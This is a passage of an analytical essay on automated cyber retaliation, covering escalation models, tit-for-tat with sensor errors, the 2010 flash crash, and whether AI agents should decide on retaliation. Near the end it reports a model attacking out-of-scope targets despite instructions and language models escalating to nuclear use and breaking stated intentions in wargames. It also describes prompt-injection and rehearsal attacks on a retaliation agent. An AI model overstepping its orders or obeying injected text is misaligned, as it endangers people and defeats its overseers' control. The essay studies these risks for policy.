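In a simple model of such an exchange, each reply does k times as much damage as the blow before it, so the nth reply does kⁿ times as much damage as the first blow. If the systems reply every ten seconds, and officials need ten minutes to understand what is happening and switch them off, there is time for 60 replies.

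| k | Size of the 60th reply | Total damage from all blows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | almost nothing | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 61 |
| 1.05 | about 19 | about 370 |
| 1.2 | about 56,000 | about 338,000 |

If the first blow costs a company $10,000 and k is 1.2, so that each blow does 1.2 times the damage of the one before, the last one costs more than half a billion dollars. If k is 0.8, the exchange dies out on its own, but its total damage is still five times that of the first blow, with about four-fifths of it done within the first minute.

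The result depends on how many replies happen before somebody can intervene. If officials could stop the machines after one minute, the last attack at a k of 1.2 would be only about three times as large as the first. Governments that answered each other once a week would take more than a year to reach the sixtieth reply, and could change their minds in any week before then.

The two sides may also use different values of k. If A replies with 0.9 times the damage it suffers and B with 1.2 times, each pair of replies multiplies the damage by 1.08. The blows are then about ten times as large after ten minutes, even though A's designers programmed restraint. If A used 0.8 instead, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the exchange would slowly shrink. One state can therefore stop the growth by restraining its own replies, but it has to know roughly how strongly the other side's system replies.

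The idea that rivals can drive each other on in this way is much older than computer networks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that feedback loops can lead to military conflict, citing Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who modelled arms races.

k could be 1.2 even if both governments ordered their systems to return exactly the damage they had suffered. If each counts 20 per cent more damage than the other side meant to inflict, perhaps because it includes lost business and overtime for engineers, every reply will be 1.2 times the last. One reason to expect such disagreements is that two adversaries may have very different ideas of what counts as a significant escalation, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod argues in *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022). The United States might see online encouragement of a separatist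 movement as free speech, while the target government sees it as a threat to its survival.

Deterrence doesn't always require a k above 1. In the two-step game, an attack does 5 units of damage to the victim but gains the attacker only 4, so a guaranteed punishment of slightly more than 4 deters it. If both sides measure damage on the same scale, k is just over 0.8 and the exchange fades. But deterring an attacker who gained 7 from the same attack would take a punishment of more than 7, which means a k above 1.4. Any reply heavy enough to deter that attacker would also keep the exchange from fading.

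### Why the real exchange would probably be shorter

The model leaves out several things that would slow the machines down, including the limited supply of weapons. Neither side is likely to have 30 cyber tools ready, each stronger than the last. If each had ten, the exchange would end after 20 blows. At a k of 1.2, the last blow would be about 32 times as strong as the first, which is still bad but far less than 56,000 times.

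Strikes also fail. Suppose one strike in ten does nothing and the other side never notices it, which ends the exchange. The chance of getting as far as the sixtieth reply is then about 1 in 560. Yet the average size of the sixtieth blow, counting it as zero in every exchange that has already stopped, is still about 100 times the first, because the rare exchange that runs for the full ten minutes ends so badly. A government could watch dozens of these exchanges fizzle out and conclude that its system was safe. (If one strike in five failed, the average would shrink too.)

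Designers might also cap the size of each reply. A cap of ten times the first attack would hold the sixtieth reply to that size, instead of 56,000 times the first attack. But the machines would keep attacking at the limit, so the total damage over ten minutes would still be more than 500 times that of the first attack.

The model also omits factors that could make escalation worse. It treats damage as a single number that rises smoothly, but a losing government might switch from cyberattacks to missiles. It also leaves out third countries. A strike that accidentally spread to country C's networks could trigger C's automatic system, leaving more than one exchange to stop.

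### Tit-for-tat with errors

A single error can start a feud even if neither side ever hits back harder than it was hit. Axelrod's best-known work is on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game two players repeat many times. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For two states with retaliation systems, cooperating would mean leaving the other's networks alone, and defecting would mean attacking them.

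Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play this game in two computer tournaments. The most successful strategy was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move (Axelrod, 2000, *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*). It never defects first, it punishes each defection once, and it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, so it seems like a sensible rule for automatic retaliation.

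Now let B's sensors make one mistake.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 2 | Holds back, but B's sensors report a strike | Holds back |
| 3 | Holds back | Strikes |
| 4 | Strikes | Holds back |
| 5 | Holds back | Strikes |

The two then take turns striking indefinitely, each retaliating for the other's last strike. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of such games, describes two tit-for-tat players in this cycle as having no real hope of getting out.

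Only another error can stop A and B from taking turns to strike. If A's sensors miss one of B's strikes, A doesn't reply and peace returns. If they report a strike when B has held back, both sides strike in every round until the next error. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the pair spends a quarter of its time at peace in the long run, half taking turns to strike, and a quarter with both striking at once. These shares don't depend on how rare the errors are. Better sensors make peace last longer, but they also make feuds last longer, because the errors that can end a feud become rarer too.

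Speed makes this worse because more frequent checks create more chances for error. Two machines that check on each other every ten seconds make 8,640 rounds of observations a day. If each machine misreads the other once in a million observations, the first feud starts after about 58 days on average. If officials on each side reviewed the evidence once a week with the same accuracy, the first feud would take nearly 10,000 years on average.

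Experiments suggest that people have trouble with strict reciprocity too. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that people cooperated less with a strict tit-for-tat partner when errors occurred. Generosity helped to overcome this.

A generous version of tit-for-tat lets some defections pass without reply. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared this with contrition, in which a player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment and doesn't hit back. Both worked well under the right conditions. But contrition is of limited use to a retaliation machine because the machine has to detect its own mistake. In the table, B's system classifies its attack as a response to a real strike, so contrition would not stop it from hitting back when punished.

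Generosity works without that knowledge and weakens deterrence less than one might expect, which is another argument against designing a machine that always fires. A machine that ignored one strike in five at random would end a feud after five incoming strikes on average. It would still answer 80 per cent of attacks, twice the 40 per cent needed to deter the attacker in the two-step game.

The opposite extreme is Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. In theory, this gives the other player the strongest possible reason never to defect. Grim Trigger finished 7th of 14 entries in Axelrod's first tournament and 52nd of 62 in his second, where it did worst of the 39 strategies that never defected first. Other programs would defect as a test, and Grim Trigger would then defect for the rest of the game, which greatly lowered both players' scores.

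Supporters of automatic retaliation could object that Grim Trigger had no way to signal its strategy in advance. Axelrod makes the same point, noting that other programs could detect the strategy only when it was too late. A state can issue a warning beforehand, which should stop attackers who believe it from experimenting, but a warning would not prevent retaliation triggered by a faulty sensor.

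### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automatic systems driving each other on is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

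At 2.32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Its designers presumably took heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers.

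High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), called this a "hot-potato" effect. During about 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program could respond by selling faster.

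The E-Mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse, though they didn't cause it, by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce. No one had designed the fall, and each program was working roughly as its owner had intended.

The last second before the market turned looks even more like an exchange between automatic retaliation systems. It involved stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), given to a Senate subcommittee, traces the sequence. With the price at 1062, one stop order put 150 contracts up for sale and pushed the price down to 1060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which took the price to 1059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1056, where more orders would have been triggered.

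At 2:45:28, a safety function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. The price steadied when trading resumed, and rose by about 40 points in the next three minutes.

Duffy chaired the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in praising its safety function. But the official report also describes prices stabilising after the pause, and FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, though five seconds might be too short after major news. A single episode can't rule out that the market would have recovered anyway. The pause gave potential buyers a moment to notice that prices were absurdly low, but it didn't correct the program that had started the trouble, which went on selling into the rising market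 until 2.51.

A partial pause elsewhere did much less good. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some individual shares, but computers sent the orders on to other trading venues that had no such protection. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold there for one cent. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered because, at that time of day, they required a 20 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which had fallen by just under 10 per cent.

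### From flash crash to flash war

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Competition could push armed forces towards this outcome even if none of them wants it. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide badly but faster. A state that keeps its people in charge may fear losing to one that doesn't, even if both would be safer with slower systems.

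High-frequency traders have already gone through a race for speed. Hammond and colleagues observe that competition forces trading programs to act much faster than their human overseers, which leaves the overseers less able to react when something goes wrong. They add that programs with similar strategies and the same signals may all react the same way at once.

Scharre's main worry is that war has no equivalent of the trading pause (Foreign Policy, 2018). In Chicago, every E-Mini order passed through one computer system, whose owner set the rules and could stop everybody at once. States share no such system. Their strikes travel over thousands of private networks, and neither side would let a third party install an off switch in its weapons.

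One state could pause its own machine, but the other state's machine would keep attacking, much as selling continued wherever New York's rules didn't apply. The closest thing states have to a shared pause is a telephone call. Axelrod notes that the United States and China agreed on a defence hotline in 2008, but that in August 2017 the top American general was still asking for a link that worked around the clock and that "can actually be used in a crisis". At one reply every ten seconds, the machines would exchange 18 attacks in the three minutes it might take to find an interpreter.

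A market crash also attracts buyers, who help to stop it. American companies were worth about as much at 2.45 as at 2.32, so anyone who bought at the bottom stood to profit, and buying pushed prices back up. By 3.08 most shares had returned to sensible levels. Exchanges can cancel absurd trades afterwards, too. In a cyber conflict, nobody makes money by stepping in to restore trust, and harm such as a hospital's hours without its records can't be undone.

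In another respect, the comparison with automated trading makes flash war look too likely. A trading program can place orders repeatedly at almost no cost, whereas an automatic retaliation system uses up scarce tools that take months to replace. Scharre was talking mostly about drones and missiles, and he thought machines might take several decades to outpace human control of large-scale war. A flash war fought purely in cyberspace could end early because the tools run out. The greater danger is probably a short exchange that does enough damage to provoke the use of other weapons.

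### Cyberattacks have rarely led to war

So far, states have seldom let cyberattacks escalate. Lohn (2025) reports in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that victims have mostly shown restraint or responded with their own cyberattacks, sometimes with arrests or sanctions, and rarely with military force.

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected some of the first systematic data in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014). They looked at 126 pairs of states with a history of hostility, the ones most likely to attack each other. Only 20 pairs engaged in cyber conflict during those years, and the incidents were limited in size and frequency. Such data leave out attacks that both sides kept quiet. But a war that began with a cyberattack would be hard to hide, so this gap is less of a problem for the finding that escalation is rare.

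Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested one possible reason in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). They asked members of the American public how the United States should respond to various attacks, and varied the means of attack separately from the damage it did. People were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. They seemed to put cyberattacks in a separate category, which works like a firebreak, the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. Officials in a real crisis might feel differently.

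Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who also wrote the 2019 article on why cyber operations make poor tools of escalation, explain this more fully in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). Besides long preparation and limited damage, they point to secrecy, which lets a victim avoid a public demand for revenge. Because attackers and spies use the same access, a government that strikes may also lose a valuable source of intelligence. In their view, cyber operations can even help calm a crisis by giving leaders an option short of force.

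### When the target is a nuclear command system

The results of a wargame about nuclear weapons are less reassuring. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players act as national leaders in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the other side's nuclear command system, and whether it had reason to fear that its own system was vulnerable.

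Teams that feared losing control of their nuclear weapons had no immediate incentive to use them first. Confidence was more dangerous than this fear, because teams with an exploit tended to trust it too much, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the other side's forces. Players who knew that their own system was vulnerable were also inclined towards pre-delegation or automation, so that they could still respond if an attack cut them off.

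That last result matters for automatic retaliation because a cyber threat to a state's command system can lead it to automate, and a rival that notices may do the same. The two could therefore create the conditions for a fast exchange while still in a slow one. Because the players were not real leaders and no cities were at risk, the game is better evidence of which temptations arise than of how often leaders would give in to them. Its results are also compatible with the calmer record, which consists mainly of attacks on targets much less important than nuclear weapons.

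### Would machines show the same restraint?

Almost everything known about restraint in cyberspace comes from cases where people could choose not to respond. Some of the causes of that restraint would remain if responses were automatic. A machine can't do more damage than its tools allow, and those tools would still take a long time to prepare.

Other causes would disappear unless a designer rebuilt them. One is the firebreak that Kreps and Schneider found, in which most people treat a cyberattack differently from a physical attack that does the same damage. The blackout rule described earlier, which retaliates when a region loses power for an hour, responds only to the damage. If the same software also controlled the response to bombs, it might treat an hour's blackout caused by malicious code and one caused by a missile as equivalent.

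Secrecy helps only if the victim can pretend that nothing happened. When Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, the Syrian government chose not to acknowledge the attack because any response risked something worse. Axelrod recommends keeping the option of staying silent after a cyberattack. A government that has announced an automatic response has given up that option, and its silence after a known attack would suggest that the system had failed.

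People can also follow instructions that nobody could write as a rule. Scharre's example, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. A human commander may not know exactly what that means but can usually interpret it sensibly. Scharre says AI systems might learn to do this too, but that he is "a little bit conservative" about it. Researchers have begun to test whether they can by having language models play wargames.

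However, human restraint has limits. In August 1964, American officials received ambiguous signs of a second North Vietnamese attack on their ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, two days after a real one. President Johnson used the reported second attack to justify widening the war, though it probably never happened. Axelrod also worries that cyberattacks provoke a particular desire for revenge because they come without warning from people who are in no danger. Pride doesn't affect software, and if its designers set k at 0.7, it will stay at 0.7 throughout a crisis. No one can guarantee that a cabinet will be as consistent. A supporter of automation could reasonably argue that a well-designed system would be more restrained than the people it replaced.

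That argument depends on the machine operating in situations like those its designers had in mind, and AI may change those situations. Lohn thinks AI is more likely to increase the number of cyberattacks than their severity. If each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of provoking a serious response, the risk of such a response is about 1 per cent after 100 attacks and 63 per cent after 10,000. But Lohn also thinks that as cyberattacks become easier, they become a more attractive way to retaliate, so a conflict is more likely to stay in cyberspace.

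Testing would not settle whether automatic responses could drive each other out of control. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation, since many of the dangers appear only when systems interact. The flash crash surprised even traders, whose programs had interacted every day. A state can test its retaliation system against a copy of itself or against its best guess at a rival's system. To test it against the rival's actual system, the two governments would have to show each other their triggers and some of their tools, which would weaken both systems.

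## Does the speed of AI strengthen or weaken the case for a human decision?

A government could make a runaway exchange less likely by having its system wait for a person to decide, but the attacker's software may not wait. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, uses this point to argue for automation. It divides a military decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can cut the time needed for the first two steps to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person takes the third. An adversary who lets a machine take all four steps could complete the cycle many times before the defender's duty officer finishes reading the first report.

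The essay also suggests that some human approvals may not be real checks. An officer who redoes the machine's work uses up much of the time the machine saved, while one who simply trusts the machine adds little. The essay accepts that some reviewers catch real mistakes and supports keeping them where they do, but holds that those mistakes are becoming rarer.

Its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021 and below a month in 2025. In 2026 it fell below a week and then below a day, and the tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028.

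The essay's example from cyberspace is repair. AI tools can now find a flaw and write a patch, which then waits for a person to approve it while attackers are already using the flaw. Supporters of automatic retaliation have to extend this argument to punishment, which they can do fairly naturally. They could argue that an AI-run attack may have disabled the power grid and begun attacking the water supply by the time a cabinet has met. They could add that ministers who always approve the software's recommendations only cause delay, and that attackers will count on a refusal if ministers sometimes give one.

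### How fast are the attacks?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a demanding test of AI hacking at the start of December 2026. Models had to take control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

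AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. More importantly for the question of human speed, the network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. Fifteen hours would give a competent security team a long time to notice something.

Real intrusions can go faster, often against weaker targets. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a tool that uses several AI agents to turn an operator's instructions into tasks. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reported that some of its users went from choosing a target to holding privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. A person still gives ARTEX its instructions, so the attacker's side has a human step too.

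The shortest times come from CrowdStrike, an American security company. It measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first foothold to their move into other parts of the network. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike (2026) credits AI with "compressing the time between intent and execution". But the company sells protection against such intruders, and its average includes intrusions that people ran by hand.

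### Three clocks

Suppose an AI agent breaks into an engineer's laptop at a power company at two in the morning. The defender may want to block the agent, find out who sent it, and punish the sender. Each of these responses has a different timescale.

There is very little time to block an attack. If the agent can leave the laptop within 27 seconds, nobody can wake a manager in time to approve disconnecting the laptop, so the software should do it without approval. A false alarm would only leave an engineer without a laptop until morning.

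Official advice on AI-run attacks is mostly about how quickly defenders respond. After AISI's test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to detect intrusions rapidly and be able to isolate and restore affected systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. The FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift on 30 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* reports that the first item on the campaign's list is "Defend at machine speed" and that the bureau offers a defensive action for every item.

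Disabling the attacker's server is also urgent while an attack is running. But it often helps the defender little more than cutting the connection on its own network, because the attacker can continue from another server. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, and the FBI thought the true number was higher.

Identifying an attacker takes longer than launching an automatic response. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British welfare benefits. On the fifth day, many claimants still couldn't use its online services and the government had not said who was responsible, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. Ministers may have known more than they said.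 A system that retaliated at machine speed would have had to act on evidence from the first few seconds. AI may shorten investigations, but it also gives attackers better ways to mislead investigators.

Punishment is the least urgent of the three. It deters through what attackers expect to happen to them, and they will care much more about whether it comes than about when.

In the two-step game, the attacker gained 4 from an attack and a punishment cost it 10. If the attacker treats a loss a year from now as 90 per cent as bad as the same loss today, a punishment that arrives after a year costs it 9, and the probability of punishment needed to deter it rises from 40 per cent to about 44 per cent. Suppose one defender retaliates within seconds on poor evidence and hits the real attacker 35 per cent of the time, while another investigates for a year and hits the real attacker 60 per cent of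 the time. On average, the attacker gains 0.5 by attacking the fast defender (4 − 3.5) and loses 1.4 by attacking the slow one (4 − 5.4).

An attacking leader who expects to lose office within the year may care little about what happens afterwards. If he counts a loss next year as less than two-thirds of the same loss today, the slow defender no longer deters him. Delay also gives the victim's own ministers time to lose interest in retaliating.

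That last worry is Schelling's commitment problem, and speed doesn't solve it. A machine that waited six months for the investigators' report and then struck without asking anyone would commit its owner as firmly as one that struck in a second. Automation helps deterrence by punishment mainly by making a response impossible to call off, rather than by making it fast.

Similarly, Lohn reports that scholars have described cyber conflict as moving at network speed at the tactical level and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Breaking into a laptop is tactical, but deciding to damage another country's customs service is strategic, even if the program that does it runs in a second.

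### Too many attacks to consider

The number of attackers using AI is a better argument for automating punishment than their speed. SiliconANGLE reported that Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's intelligence work, said the company had tracked about 26 "agentic adversaries", groups that use AI agents in their intrusions, in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. If ministers have to approve every punishment, they may run out of time.

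Suppose a council can consider 50 serious attacks a year and punishes the culprit in each. With 100 attacks a year, an attacker faces a 50 per cent chance of punishment, which is enough to deter it in the two-step game. If AI raises the number of attacks to 500, the chance falls to 10 per cent and deterrence fails, although the council is as resolute as before.

However, the council could decide on whole campaigns instead of single attacks, as Japan's National Security Council plans to do. If ten groups carried out all 500 attacks, it could make ten decisions. Each punishment would then have to outweigh the gains from a whole campaign. A group that carried out 50 attacks would gain 200, so a punishment of 10 wouldn't deter it. A punishment large enough to deter it seems too severe to impose without a human decision. Automatic approval also wouldn't help if attribution was the bottleneck,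 because the council would still be waiting to learn whom to punish.

### An attack on the power to retaliate

Speed would matter for punishment if an attack could destroy the victim's means of retaliating or kill the people who can order retaliation. The victim would then have to strike within minutes or not at all. This fear led to Perimeter, and wargame players who knew that their nuclear command system was vulnerable felt the same pressure.

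If a small country keeps its hackers, their tools and their access to foreign networks in one building, an attacker could remove its whole cyber threat by wiping every computer there. AI models needed hours in AISI's test, but that does not make the country safer, because an attacker can spend months getting in quietly and then wipe everything in a moment.

But an automatic retaliation system would depend on the same building, or a similar one. An attack that disabled the operators' computers would probably disable the automatic system too. The country would do better to keep copies of its tools on disconnected computers and a second team in another city. That team might have to find new ways into the attacker's networks, which could take months, but the country can delay a punishment that long.

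A state with armed forces has less reason to fear that a cyberattack will leave it unable to respond. An attack might ground its aircraft for a few days or confuse its supply system, but it can't sink a submarine, and it would have to disrupt many separate systems to leave a large military with no way to respond. The attacker would also risk armed retaliation, because threats of armed force are most believable when the victim has just suffered a national catastrophe.

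An attack that cut ministers off from their commanders for two days would delay an order by two days. An attacker would normally need bombs or missiles to kill the people who can give orders. The cyberattack would then be the start of an ordinary war, and the victim would soon know who it was fighting.

The argument from speed still has some merit for a state with no forces able to reach the attacker, no ally willing to act for it and a cyber unit it can't disperse. Such a state is also the least likely to have the money and the stock of tools that a reliable retaliation system needs.

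### What people do under pressure

Keeping a human decision is worthwhile only if people decide well, and the record is mixed. The usual example of good judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later admitted he had not been certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

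In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the Tornado's electronic identification system was probably not working. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the Patriot system. The inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

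The Patriot crew were in the loop, but their approval did nothing to correct the computer. Petrov was better placed than they were because he had a second source of evidence and a reason to think the warning implausible, and his job was to report the alarm, not to fire. The crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew least were slightly wary of it, and those who knew most were more balanced. Few participants had ever had to identify an aircraft in real life, so the study is better evidence of how trust in AI varies with knowledge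 than of how often trained officers err.

It also complicates the Cipher Brief's point that AI's mistakes are becoming rarer. Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and an alert reviewer catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. An improved version makes only 10, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches 2, so 8 get through. The software has improved tenfold, but the number of bad strikes has barely fallen. These numbers are invented, but the danger that reviewers will trust the software too much to catch its mistakes grows as the software improves.

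All this is a strong argument against relying on an officer with a ten-second countdown. It is a much weaker argument against human control of punishment, because that decision doesn't have to be made as quickly as the Patriot crew's. Officials who have three weeks can send the evidence to a second team that hasn't seen the software's answer, ask an ally what it knows, and telephone the government they suspect. They may still get it wrong, as Washington first did in Solar Sunrise, but they have a better chance of catching their mistakes.

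### A fixed rule or an agent with judgment

Kahn's imaginary computer and the blackout rule both follow fixed instructions. A government could instead give the evidence to an AI agent, tell it what to protect and what to avoid, and let it decide whether to retaliate. A good agent might notice that the target was a hospital, or that somebody was blacking out a region for 55 minutes every evening to avoid triggering the rule. It could also follow a vague instruction such as "respond to grave disruption", which a simple program can't.

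However, an agent that can decide to spare a hospital can also decide not to retaliate at all. Attackers will be unsure what it will decide, as they were with a minister, and the system was meant to remove that doubt. The agent might be firmer than a minister because it has no voters to please and no career to protect. But attackers have to believe that, and a government can't prove it by publishing the agent's instructions, because the same instructions can lead to different decisions.

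An attacker may also try to trick the agent into not retaliating. According to TechRadar's account of the CrowdStrike report, adversaries already attack AI systems with malicious prompts, text written to make a model do something its owner doesn't want. A hacker could leave comments in the malicious code describing the operation as an authorised exercise. A forger could use the same method to make the agent retaliate against the wrong country.

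Worse, an adversary may be able to rehearse its attacks, which it cannot do against a human defence minister. If the government built its agent on a commercial model, a rival could rent the same model, guess at the instructions and try a thousand attacks on this approximate copy to see which ones it lets pass. Suppose the agent retaliates against 60 per cent of attacks overall, well above the 40 per cent needed in the two-step game. If it answers 90 per cent of blackouts but only 10 per cent of attacks that slowly corrupt tax records, an attacker who has found this out will corrupt tax records. The government may not know about the gap if it never tested that kind of attack.

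The owner could replace the agent often enough to make attackers' rehearsals useless. But each replacement would also change the threat, and a policy can't deter attackers who have no way of knowing what it is.

A fixed program can fire for the wrong reason, but only at targets somebody gave it, whereas an AI agent may exceed its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that in September 2026 AISI found that a frontier model had attacked out-of-scope targets in simulation.

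### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of how AI agents handle threats. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more extreme than the player intended.

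Accounts differ over what happened in 95 per cent of the games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats, but the same page quotes Payne, a professor there, as saying that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. His paper reports that both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and that at least one side reached the level he labels tactical use in 20 games.

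The second figure probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne ranks the options on a numerical scale that the models couldn't see, and counts everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. Two of those options, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities, not attacks. Payne notes that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games in which no model fired later, there would still be 17 games with actual nuclear strikes, or 81 per cent.

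GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when games had deadlines. Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its most extreme moves rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between a threat against cities and a final warning. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

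However, the deadlines came with different stories. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant "total annihilation". A model that escalated there may have been responding to the story rather than the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of that scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline. This supports his reading, but he gives no figures for it. The game also awarded victory to whoever held more territory at the deadline, so a player that was behind had nothing to lose by gambling on the last turn, unlike a real government, which would have to live with the consequences.

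Payne also argues that high credibility can speed up escalation. If each side believes that the other will carry out its threats, deterrence theory expects both to be careful. He points to the games in which each model played itself:

| Players | Did each side find the other credible? | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | Yes | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Yes | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
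| Gemini against Gemini | No | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. In the other two, the pair with the least credibility went nuclear fastest, and the second credible pair never got past announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. One game out of three can show that credible threats don't guarantee calm, but not that credibility caused the escalation.

The figures on how often the agents kept their promises are more useful for judging an AI agent as a commitment device, because they come from hundreds of turns. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced about 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's actions matched its announcements when little was at stake, but its most aggressive actions usually went beyond them. Conditional threats led the opponent to back down on the next turn only 27 per cent of the time. The agents had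 no orders to keep their promises. A government could give such an order, but it would still have to find out whether the agent obeyed when obeying meant losing.

Scoring also affects another of Payne's results, that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. A model lost territory when it conceded, and nothing in the game compensated for the loss. The models are no longer the latest, there were only 21 games, and the turns had no length in seconds, so the study provides little evidence about machine speed itself.

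Even so, the deadline result should worry anyone who plans to let an agent retaliate. A government might test its agent in a hundred calm scenarios and find it restrained. If an adversary then issued an ultimatum that expired at midnight, the agent could behave in ways the government had never seen.

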